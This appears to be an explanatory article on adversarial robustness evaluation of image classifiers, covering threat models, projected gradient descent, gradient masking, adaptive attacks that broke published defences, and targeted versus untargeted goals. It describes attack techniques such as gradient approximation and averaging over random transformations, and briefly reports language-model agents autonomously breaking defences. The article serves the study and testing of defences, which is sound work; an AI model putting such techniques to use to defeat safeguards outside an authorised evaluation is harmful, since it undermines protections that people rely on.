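# Untargeted white-box attacks in robustness evaluation: the threat model and the choice of attack loss

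## What does a robustness evaluation measure?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Today it is nearly always a neural network, a long chain of simple numerical operations whose settings (the weights) come from training on labelled examples. Evaluators usually grade a classifier by its clean accuracy, the share of pictures outside its training set that it labels correctly. In a robustness evaluation, an attacker may alter each picture slightly before the classifier receives it, and the evaluator counts how often the label is still right.

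When the alteration works, the altered picture is called an *adversarial example*. The term goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that an imperceptible, carefully chosen change to a test image could alter a network's prediction. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, which changed its label from "panda" to "gibbon" in GoogLeNet, a strong classifier of the time. No pixel value moved by more than 0.007 on the network's input scale, which is the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and the two pictures look the same to a person. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the result.

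### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

Before it returns a label, the network computes one score per class. These scores are the *logits*, and the label is simply the class with the highest one. A function called *softmax* turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(K))]

Here K is the number of classes. For example, a toy network with three classes (panda, gibbon and bear) might give a picture of a panda the logits 2.0, 1.0 and −1.0. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%. Softmax never changes the order, so the logits and the probabilities give the same label.

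*Cross-entropy* is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to a stated class. For panda, it is −log 0.705, or about 0.35. It would be 0 if the probability of panda were 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. Training adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy of the true class, while an attacker can raise it by adjusting the picture without changing the weights.

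### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness means little without a *threat model*, the stated assumptions about the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides these assumptions into goals, knowledge and capabilities, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the same headings in its taxonomy of attacks.

- **Goal.** With an *untargeted* goal, the attacker succeeds if the model outputs any class other than the true one. With a *targeted* goal, only one chosen wrong class will do. A gibbon label on the panda is a success for the first attacker. For a second attacker who wanted "bear", it is a failure.
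- **Knowledge.** A *white-box* attacker knows the full network and its defence, including the weights. A *black-box* attacker lacks the weights, and has to query the model or try out examples made on another one. Evaluators normally assume the white-box case, because a defence that depends on secrecy may collapse once the secret is out.
- **Capabilities.** This covers what the attacker can touch, and how much of it. In a typical recent statement, Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, let the attacker add a bounded change to the input of a finished model, but not alter the training data or the weights.

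The bound on that change is the *perturbation budget*, ε. Evaluations most often measure the size of a change with the maximum norm, written ℓ∞, which is the largest change to any single number in the picture. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of ε = 8/255 allows a value of 120 to become anything from 112 to 128, a change of up to about 3% of the range in either direction.

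Although this allowance is small, the attacker may use it on every value at once. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values, three for each of its 32 × 32 pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues worked out the effect on a score that is a weighted sum of its inputs. If the attacker moves each of n inputs by ε in whichever direction raises the sum, and the weights have an average size of m, the sum rises by ε × m × n. With n = 3,072, m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the rise is about 0.96, nearly the whole gap between panda and gibbon in the toy network. The effects of random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out.

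Budgets follow convention. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust models, use 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. These values are small enough that the true label should stay the same for every allowed change. Real attackers need not respect such a limit, and Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-bounded threat models match real threats badly. They defend the practice on the grounds that a model which fails under these conditions will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too. Robustness within a stated distance is also a precise claim that can be refuted. An attack that exceeds the distance may be informative, but it has not broken the defence.

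### Robust accuracy, and why attacks only bound it

Fix the threat model: an untargeted goal, full knowledge, and a budget ε in the maximum norm. Call an input robust if the classifier outputs the true class for *every* allowed perturbation, including no change at all. True *robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that are robust. In symbols, for N test pictures x(i) with true labels y(i) and a classifier f, it is

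(1/N) × the number of i for which f(x(i) + δ) = y(i) for all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

It is not feasible to test all the permitted versions of a picture one by one. With a budget of 8/255, most colour values have 17 permitted settings, so one CIFAR-10 picture has up to 17 to the power 3,072 permitted versions, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. Some exact methods avoid trying every version, but the problem is NP-hard even for very small networks, as Croce and colleagues note, so no known method avoids an explosive growth in computation in the worst case. Random sampling does not help much either. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

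Evaluators instead run an attack, a procedure that searches the allowed region for a perturbation that causes an error, and count the inputs on which it finds none. Every error it finds is real, since anyone can feed the altered picture to the network and check the label. An input on which it finds nothing may be robust, or may have an adversarial example that the search missed. The accuracy that remains after the attack is therefore an *upper bound* on true robust accuracy.

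A weak attack therefore always makes the model look more robust than it is, whereas chance can push an estimate of ordinary test accuracy up or down. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) showed how large this error can be. PixelDefend, a defence that cleans up the picture before classifying it, had kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the original type of test. The paper's stronger attack reduced this to less than 10%, so at least 65 of the 75 points had come from the weakness of the earlier attack.

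*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a mean clean accuracy of 87.49% and a mean robust accuracy of 53.44% at 8/255 for 98 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. The most robust model had a robust accuracy of 75.28% and a clean accuracy of 93.6%. All the robust figures give the share of images still classified correctly after AutoAttack, a strong, fixed set of attacks, so here too the true values could be lower.

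Certified methods prove for particular inputs that no allowed perturbation causes an error. The share of inputs with such a proof is a *lower* bound on robust accuracy, often a loose one. For one network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this bound nearly meets the upper bound from attacks. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) cites a verified robust accuracy of 93.32% and reports 93.96% accuracy under its own attacks.

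Some papers instead report an *attack success rate*, the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker achieves the stated goal. This usually differs from 100% minus robust accuracy because the denominators differ. Jung and Szyller compute the success rate over only the inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, but compute robust accuracy over the whole test set. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy fell from 87.14% to 44.04% under attack. By Jung and Szyller's definition, the untargeted attack success rate is (87.14 − 44.04)/87.14, or 49.5%, while the network misclassifies 56% of all the images.

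### Projected gradient descent

The standard search procedure is *projected gradient descent*, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the usual test. It needs an *attack loss* L, a function of the picture and the true label that the attacker wants to make large. (The name says "descent" although the attacker climbs. Climbing L is the same as descending −L.) The procedure starts from

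x₀ = x + random noise, each value between −ε and ε

and then repeats, for a fixed number of steps,

xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

The symbol ∇ₓ L stands for the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. It lists, for each colour value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. Computing it directly requires the weights, which a white-box attacker has.

*The random start* begins the search at a random point in the allowed region instead of at the original image, where the gradient may be uninformative. It also lets the attacker retry from different points. On an MNIST network, Mądry and colleagues measured 91.8% accuracy after 100 steps from a single start and 89.3% when the attacker could use the best of 20 starts.

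*The signed step* moves every colour value by the same amount α, up where the gradient entry is positive and down where it is negative. This follows from the maximum norm, which limits the change to each value separately. Near the current picture, a small step d changes the loss by roughly the sum of g(i) × d(i), where g is the gradient. If no d(i) may exceed α in size, each term is largest when d(i) is α with the sign of g(i). Even a value with a tiny gradient moves the full α, because moving it does not reduce how far the others can move.

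*The projection* returns the picture to the allowed region. In the maximum norm, this means clipping each value separately. Suppose a colour value starts at 120, the budget is 8 and the step is 2, on the 0–255 scale. The random start puts the value at 125. Two upward steps take it to 127 and then 129, and the projection brings it back to 128. Implementations also clip values to the range 0 to 255.

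After the last step, the evaluator runs the classifier on the final picture and checks the label. The measured accuracy depends on how thoroughly the attack searches for a higher loss. For example, Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single signed step, to 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and to 45.8% under twenty steps. The network was the same throughout, so the attacks account for the ten-point difference between the first result and the last.

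Mądry and colleagues conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find local maxima of the loss much higher than those PGD finds. Even if this is right, it applies only to the function the attacker uses as L, and PGD does not specify which function to use.

### The goal and the loss

Attack success is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right. This function is flat almost everywhere because a tiny change to a pixel almost never flips the label, so its gradient is zero and PGD can't use it to choose a step. The attacker needs a smoother function, which Croce and Hein call a surrogate. The typical first choice is cross-entropy on the true class, whose gradient mixes the logits of all the classes.

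A surrogate loss can conflict with the objective it replaces. Here is the toy panda picture again, with two altered versions that an attacker might reach within the budget.

| Picture | Logits (panda, gibbon, bear) | Probability of panda | Cross-entropy | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0, 1.0, −1.0 | 70.5% | 0.35 | panda |
| Version A | 1.3, 1.5, −1.0 | 43.1% | 0.84 | gibbon |
| Version B | 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 | 35.6% | 1.03 | panda |

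Suppose that, of two altered versions of a picture, A is an adversarial example and B is not, yet B has the higher cross-entropy. An attacker who keeps whichever version has the highest loss would choose B and record a failure. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* and found this problem in several of the original evaluations. The loss used was a poor proxy for success, so even a perfect optimiser could have failed to find an adversarial example.

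The attacker's goal is part of the threat model. It determines which outcomes count as errors, and therefore which quantity the evaluation is meant to measure. The attack loss is only a tool for reaching that goal. Changing the loss does not change the true robust accuracy, only how close the upper bound is to it.

The attacker's goal and the attack loss are easy to confuse because both can be called "targeted". An attacker with an untargeted goal can use a targeted loss, for example by choosing "bear" and taking steps that lower the cross-entropy of bear instead of raising that of panda. If the model then classifies the picture as a gibbon, the attack has missed bear but achieved the untargeted goal, so the evaluator must count the input as broken. If two attacks on a model use different losses under the same threat model, their scores are both upper bounds on the same robust accuracy, and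 the lower one is the better estimate. This doesn't hold for scores obtained under different goals, because they estimate different quantities.

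## Why assume that the attacker knows the whole network?

True robust accuracy does not depend on what the attacker knows. In practice, though, evaluators can only estimate it by searching for adversarial examples, and someone who can see the network's weights usually searches far better than someone who can't.

### What a white-box attacker knows

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) assume that a white-box attacker knows the network's architecture (the layout of its operations), its weights and the full details of the defence. If the defence makes random choices at test time, the attacker knows how likely each choice is, but not which one will come up. NIST also includes knowledge of the training data, and uses "gray-box" for anything between white-box and black-box, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights.

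Hiding the random draws protects less than one might expect. One defence for ImageNet resized each picture, originally 299 pixels wide and high, to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels, and then placed it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame. A picture with side r has (332 − r)² possible positions, which makes 12,528 combinations over all the sizes. The attacker doesn't know which combination the classifier will use, but can draw others from the same distribution, compute the gradient for each, and follow the average:

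∇ₓ E[L(t(x), y)] ≈ (1/n) × [∇ₓ L(t₁(x), y) + … + ∇ₓ L(tₙ(x), y)]

Here t is the random transformation, E is the average over all its possible values, and t₁ to tₙ are the attacker's own draws. This method is called *expectation over transformation*. The defence's developers had measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed an attack over many more combinations as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used averaged gradients to bring the accuracy down to 0% at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) on a scale from 0 to 1, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

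### Arguments for full knowledge

The oldest argument comes from cryptography. Kerckhoffs' principle (1883) holds that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to classifiers and say that the evaluator should assume the attacker knows how the defence works, even in a black-box threat model.

The principle allows a key, so a defender may keep something secret. Carlini and colleagues require that the secret be easy to replace if it leaks, and that an attacker who queries the system be unable to extract it. Generating new randomness for each input meets both requirements. Adding the same random vector to every output fails the second, because the attacker can subtract the expected output from the observed one to recover the vector.

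A network's weights make a poor key by these standards. Replacing them requires retraining the network, and an attack on the old weights may still work on the new ones, because adversarial examples often transfer between models, even ones with different architectures and training data. A stolen cryptographic key, by contrast, can't decrypt messages encrypted with its replacement.

Assuming full knowledge also makes a robustness claim easier to test. Athalye and colleagues give an example of such a claim, that a model is 90% accurate under perturbations of at most 0.031 in the maximum norm, against an attacker with full white-box access. Anyone with the code can refute this by producing enough adversarial examples. If a claim covers only attackers who don't know some part of the defence, its proponents can answer a successful attack by saying that the attacker knew too much. Athalye and colleagues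 also reject artificial limits on computing power. A model is no more robust if an adversarial example takes ten seconds to find instead of one.

Finally, a white-box attacker can do anything that a black-box attacker can, simply by ignoring the weights. This gives an ordering:

true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under the best white-box attack ≤ accuracy under the best black-box attack

A model that is robust to white-box attackers is also robust to attackers who know less about it. For language models, *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) treats white-box results as an upper bound on worst-case robustness and a conservative estimate of robustness to less informed attackers.

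A model that resists attackers with imperfect knowledge may still be vulnerable to white-box attackers. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) cites a study of realistic settings in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, while white-box attackers succeeded 100% of the time. An evaluator who had run only the imperfect-knowledge attacks would have missed most of the vulnerability.

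The ordering holds for the *best* attack of each kind, however, and an evaluator only has the attacks that somebody actually ran.

### Oblivious and adaptive attackers

Standard attacks may work badly on a new defence because their designers tuned them on old ones. An attacker who knows the defence would find out why an attack fails and change it. The evaluator has to do the same, or the evaluation doesn't test the defence against an attacker with full knowledge. Athalye and colleagues use *adaptive attack* to mean an attack built after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of that defence and restricted only by the threat model. NIST's definition of a white-box attack includes adaptive attacks.

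An *oblivious* attacker doesn't know that there is a defence. Carlini and Wagner introduced this attacker in 2017 to show that some defences failed even against such a weak opponent, but other researchers then treated resisting it as a standard to meet. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) examined two defences from that year's CVPR, a major computer vision conference. One of them, the High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser, cleaned each picture with a trained neural network and passed the result to an ordinary classifier. Its developers acknowledged that the attacks they called white-box were oblivious.

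In this design, an oblivious attacker computes the gradient of the classifier alone and produces a perturbation of the kind the denoiser has learned to remove. An attacker who knows about the denoiser computes the gradient through both the denoiser and the classifier, and so looks for a perturbation that still works after denoising. Athalye and Carlini ran unmodified PGD on the combined network. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, accuracy fell to 0%. The other defence, Pixel Deflection, replaced random pixels with neighbouring ones before removing noise, and its accuracy also fell to 0% after they adapted the attack. The budget was stricter than those in the original papers.

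Athalye and Carlini object that security against oblivious attackers has no practical use. Many earlier schemes already provided it, and any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place. Even a black-box attacker may know which defence is in use and lack only its exact parameters.

### Gradient masking and the nine defences of 2018

A defence can also fool an attacker who knows about it but relies on a standard gradient method. In *gradient masking*, the model's gradients do not lead to adversarial examples that nevertheless exist. Athalye and colleagues use the term *obfuscated gradients* for masking that follows from the design of the defence, and they distinguish three causes. Some defences contain steps with no useful gradient, such as rounding. In others, random choices make a single gradient unreliable. Very long chains of computation can make gradients shrink to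 almost nothing or grow out of control. (Very large logits can cause numerical trouble of their own.)

Averaging over random draws deals with the second cause. Athalye and colleagues introduced *backward pass differentiable approximation*, or BPDA, to deal with the first. If a defence rounds every colour value to one decimal place, both 0.43 and 0.431 become 0.4, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. With BPDA, the attacker runs the picture through the real defence, rounding included, to obtain the output, but computes the gradient as if rounding left the value unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong, but since 0.4 is close to 0.43, it is usually good enough if the attack takes more steps.

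Their study covered the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. It excluded two papers with proofs and one that claimed only black-box security. They attacked each defence within the threat model of its original paper, running between 100 and 10,000 steps as needed. Their attacks were untargeted on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and targeted on ImageNet.

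Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Of these, Athalye and colleagues circumvented six completely and one partially. Some of the falls were steep:

| Defence | Data | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations, strongest versions | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
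| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |

Some of the defences counted as completely broken still kept a little accuracy under attack. PixelDefend, which Uesato and colleagues also broke, kept 9%, and a method for detecting adversarial examples kept 5%. Defense-GAN, which replaces each picture with a similar one from a generative model, was only partially broken and kept 55% on MNIST.

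Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a string of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The string changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. Its developers combined it with *adversarial training*, in which the network learns from adversarial examples generated during training. Under the adapted attack, the combination had 30% accuracy, compared with 47% for adversarial training without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the developers' use of a weak attack to generate the training examples, so the network never learned to resist a strong one.

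Plain adversarial training, from Mądry and colleagues, was one of the two defences that didn't rely on obfuscated gradients. The other was a variant of it that kept 15% accuracy at half the perturbation budget. The new attacks could not push accuracy below what the developers had claimed for either defence. The study took every eligible paper from the conference, so choosing only weak targets can't explain the result, though nine papers from one year is a small sample.

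### When a black-box attack does better

Some of these failures were visible in the original results. The developers of thermometer encoding reported 80% accuracy under their white-box attack and 67% under a transfer attack, which used adversarial examples made on a different model. The transfer attack lowered accuracy more, despite using less information about the network. A white-box attacker could also have used the transferred examples, so white-box robust accuracy was at most 67%, not 80%.

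The threat model limits what the attacker may know and how far the picture may change. It does not prescribe a method. When a gradient attack does worse than a black-box attack, the likely explanation is that the gradients are misleading. Athalye and colleagues list this among five warning signs of masking:

- a single-step attack does better than one with many steps;
- a black-box attack does better than a white-box attack;
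- an attack with an unlimited budget fails on some inputs;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none;
- a larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Carlini and colleagues recommend also comparing the attacks image by image, because an average can hide cases where the gradient attack failed and a gradient-free attack succeeded. There should be very few such cases.

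Researchers still dispute what the threat model permits. Carlini (2024, *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*) examined SABRE, an input-filtering defence accepted that year at IEEE S&P, a top security conference. The SABRE paper reported 83.57% accuracy on one speech data set without an attack and 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD. It also reported about 93% accuracy with a perturbation budget of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker with that budget can turn every picture the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

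SABRE's evaluation code had replaced a useful gradient with a poor approximation. Carlini changed one line to remove the replacement, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% at 8/255. SABRE's developers replied that their threat model covered only gradient-based attacks, which excluded gradient-free attacks and random noise. Carlini answered that anyone who can compute a gradient can also ignore it and use only the loss. The developers then released three revised versions of the code, and Carlini broke each of them. He broke the last by reversing the direction of the PGD steps, which reduced accuracy to 4%.

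Passing all five checks does not rule out masking either. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) gave a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. Parametric Noise Injection adds random noise inside the network and shows none of the warning signs. They trained networks with and without it on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked them with ten steps of PGD at 4/255. Accuracy was 50.9% without the noise and 60.6% with it. When the attacker averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.5%, below that of the network without noise. Gradient-free attacks might not have revealed the problem, because randomised models tend to defeat those too, as Carlini and colleagues warn.

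### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

Evaluation practice changed quickly after these results. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that developers tested almost no defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-examined thirteen defences to see whether these tests had solved the problem.

They chose defences from three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, taking only one where several shared an idea. They fixed the list before attacking and reported on every defence on it. For each defence, they read the paper and the code, wrote down hypotheses about why the original evaluation might have failed, and built an attack to test them. They circumvented all thirteen defences, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of a comparable undefended model. They also contacted the developers of every defence, and all but one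 group replied and acknowledged that the attacks worked.

Nearly all of these defences had already faced attacks that their developers described as adaptive. Often the developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without considering what attack their own defence required. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. They found that a black-box attack could optimise the loss better than a gradient attack on several defences. One defence, k-Winners-Take-All, kept only the largest values in each layer and set the rest to zero. It was designed to destroy the gradient by making small changes to the image cause large jumps inside the network.

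Tramèr and colleagues deliberately picked defences that use a range of ideas, so their study doesn't measure how often defences in general fail. It does show that the word "adaptive" in a paper guarantees little. They conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences.

That conclusion may not last. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break published defences on their own. The best agent succeeded on 75% of the exercises written for teaching but only 13% of the defences with real research code, where a stronger language model reached 21%. These figures date from March 2025. AI agents have since become much better at programming, so the figures probably understate what is possible now.

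### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Critics have long objected that this style of evaluation has little to do with security. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) complained that papers on defences mostly studied abstract "toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients.

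Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a company's working detector of phishing pages (fake websites that steal passwords). According to NIST's summary, they identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, although the researchers' own slides give 9,000 uncertain samples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of optimisation. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the teams in first and third place relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The researchers concede at the end of their talk, however, that they cannot yet prove their general claim.

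Recent work still raises this objection. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that attackers on network intrusion detectors do not have the gradients and usually cannot query the system. NIST calls the white-box assumptions "very strong" and black-box attacks the most practical, but recommends strong adaptive attacks for testing defences.

Raff and colleagues turn the objection into a calculation. Let an ordinary model have accuracy A, let a share p of its inputs be attacks, and suppose that every attack on it succeeds. A robust model stops the attacks but makes ordinary errors more often, which lowers its accuracy by z. If all errors cost the same, the error rates are

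ordinary model: (1 − p)(1 − A) + p = 1 − A + Ap

robust model: 1 − A + z

The robust model is therefore worth having only if z is less than A × p. With A = 95% and p = 1%, it must lose less than 0.95 points of clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, so compared with an ordinary network at 95%, it would be worth having only if attacks made up more than about 8% of all inputs. This calculation leaves out the extra cost of training. On the other hand, a successful attack may do far more damage than an ordinary mistake, and Raff and colleagues accept that this could reverse the result. They rate white-box attacks of this kind "impractical" for the average company, because someone with that much access usually has an easier way to do harm.

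This is a good argument about which model a company should buy, but a weaker one against white-box testing, because the company still needs to know how robust the robust model is. Carlini and colleagues distinguish several purposes for an evaluation. A weaker attacker may be enough when the purpose is to protect a particular spam filter from outsiders, but not when it is to estimate the worst case or compare machine perception with human perception, because the attacker is then only a tool for finding errors. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) likewise defends white-box tests, arguing that robustness research mainly seeks long-term insight and only secondarily the immediate protection of deployed systems. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still treats white-box tests as the focus of rigorous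 evaluation.

Real attackers sometimes have the weights. Raff and colleagues name two exceptions to their rating: a company may have its data stolen, or may ship the model to users who can take it apart. Attackers can also get the weights if the model is openly released. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, studied a classifier that helped Gmail send suspicious files to the right malware scanner. Google had published the classifier's exact weights, so a full white-box attack was realistic. Small changes to a file misled the classifier in 90% of cases. Nasr and colleagues agree that gradient attacks are very rare in practice. The defence that Google later deployed depends partly on keeping a small set of secrets, and it made attacks much harder but not impossible.

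An attacker without the weights can train a substitute model, use its gradients to craft adversarial inputs, and try those on the target. NIST reports that researchers used such a substitute to evade a commercial email filter. Raff and colleagues cite low success rates for attackers with partial knowledge, which suggests that this approach is much less reliable than having the weights. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge. A developer can reasonably offer such a defence, provided the stated threat model makes the limit clear.

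These replies do little to answer the complaint about norm-bounded changes. A malicious file has to keep working, but it doesn't have to resemble the original. Nasr and colleagues point out that changing 100 bytes is not inherently more noticeable than changing 10. Fraudsters who tried to fool the identity service ID.me wore masks or used deepfakes, which no small pixel budget covers. A model that withstands every change within the budget may therefore still be unsafe. Carlini and colleagues recommend that defences claiming general robustness also be tested on rotated, shifted and corrupted images for this reason.

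## Why must a defence withstand untargeted attacks?

Even when the attacker has full knowledge and a fixed budget, an evaluator must still decide which errors count as a success for the attacker. Evaluations of defences usually count any error, because this untargeted goal includes every targeted one. An attack that produces a chosen wrong label has also produced an error.

### Any error is a hit on some target

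Take a picture with true label y. For each wrong class k, let T(k) be the set of allowed perturbations that make the classifier output k. Let U be the set of allowed perturbations that make it output anything other than y. Then

U = the union of T(k) over all classes k ≠ y

This follows because the classifier returns exactly one label for every input. For a perturbation in U, that label is some class k ≠ y, so the perturbation belongs to T(k). Conversely, a perturbation in T(k) with k ≠ y produces a label other than y, so it belongs to U.

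U is therefore empty exactly when every T(k) is empty, so a picture that resists the untargeted goal also resists every targeted goal. Resisting a single target does not guarantee resisting the untargeted goal. If no allowed change gets the panda classified as a bear, T(bear) is empty, but T(gibbon) may not be.

The same relation holds for distances: the smallest change that causes any error is the minimum, over all wrong classes, of the smallest change that produces that class. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, measured these distances on an undefended ImageNet network, using 1,000 pictures that it had classified correctly. Their attacks reached the goal every time, with these average changes on a scale from 0 to 1:

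| Attacker's goal | Euclidean distance | Maximum change to any value |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong class | 0.32 | 0.004 |
| A random wrong class | 0.96 | 0.006 |
| The least likely class | 2.22 | 0.01 |

A maximum change of 0.01 is less than 3/255, within the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. The attacker can therefore usually reach even the hardest class on an undefended network, so the choice of goal barely affects the result of the evaluation. The choice matters much more when a defence blocks attacks towards some classes but not others.

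### A strong result for an attack, a weak one for a defence

A targeted success is the more impressive result for someone presenting an attack, because it shows that the attacker can choose the error and also counts as an untargeted success. Athalye and colleagues call targeted examples "strictly harder" to generate, which is one reason they used random targets for the two ImageNet defences in their 2018 study. They add that showing robustness to untargeted attacks is the harder task for a defender.

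Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) draw the same distinction in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. An attack is stronger if it can produce targeted examples rather than only untargeted ones, but a defence that resists only targeted attacks is weaker than one that resists untargeted attacks.

Tramèr and colleagues observe that most papers report whichever result is stronger for their purpose, so papers on attacks tend to run targeted attacks and papers on defences untargeted ones. Carlini and Wagner, who were presenting attacks, left the untargeted goal out of their main comparisons because they considered it less powerful. The developer of a defence can't leave it out for that reason.

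An extreme case shows how much a targeted test can miss. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so each picture has 999 wrong ones. Suppose an attacker can make the model predict exactly three of them for each picture. If an evaluator picks one wrong class at random as the target for each picture and runs a perfect attack, the attack succeeds with probability 3/999, or about 0.3%. In a test of 1,000 pictures, that is three successes on average, and about one such test in twenty would have none. Yet an attacker who wants any error can succeed on every picture, so the untargeted robust accuracy is zero.

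Real measurements can show a similar gap. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) trained an ImageNet model so that its loss would change almost linearly around each training picture, which makes gradients more reliable. They tested it on 1,000 pictures at 4/255. Their random-target attack succeeded on 0.40% of the pictures, or about four. Their untargeted attack left 47.0% accuracy, so the model misclassified 530 pictures, including any it had got wrong before the attack. The 0.40% is a fair estimate of how often an attacker with a randomly assigned target would succeed, but it gives almost no information about how often an attacker can make the model err.

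### Which target?

Evaluators who run targeted attacks have to choose a target class for each picture. A common choice is a random wrong class. Another is the least likely class, the one the model gives the lowest probability on the unaltered picture. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced an attack that targets this class by repeatedly altering the picture to lower the cross-entropy for that class. They wanted to cause more striking mistakes, such as labelling a dog as an airplane. An evaluator can also target the most likely wrong class, or try every wrong class and keep the easiest.

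The most likely wrong class is usually easy to reach because its logit trails the correct class's by the least. But the budget needed also depends on how fast the attacker can close the gap. In the toy network from the first section, gibbon trails panda by 1 point and bear trails it by 3. Suppose that each extra 1/255 of budget lets the attacker close the gibbon gap by up to 0.1 points, or the bear gap by up to 0.4. Reaching gibbon then takes a budget of 10/255, and reaching bear takes 7.5/255. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker can reach bear but not gibbon, even though the model assigns gibbon a much higher probability.

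The least likely class is typically the hardest target, as Carlini and Wagner's distances suggest. The choice matters even with few classes. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) reports one CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under three versions of 20-step PGD: 73.05% with least likely targets, 70.11% with random targets and 53.02% with the untargeted attack. True robust accuracy is therefore at most 53.02%, so the random-target figure overstates it by at least 17 points. Longer attacks would probably not close this gap, since going from 10 to 20 steps lowered the random-target figure by only 0.13 points.

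### Hitting the target and leaving the true class

A picture under a targeted attack can end up with the true label, the target label or some third label. The shares of these outcomes add up to 100%:

accuracy + target hits + other errors = 100%

An evaluator can report how often a targeted attack hit its target or how often the model still gave the true label. These measures differ when the model chooses a third class. Engstrom and colleagues report both for an attack on an ImageNet defence, with random targets and a budget of 16/255. The attack hit its target on 98.6% of the images and left 0.6% accuracy, so about 0.8% of the images ended up in a third class. The two measures nearly agree here because the attack almost always succeeded.

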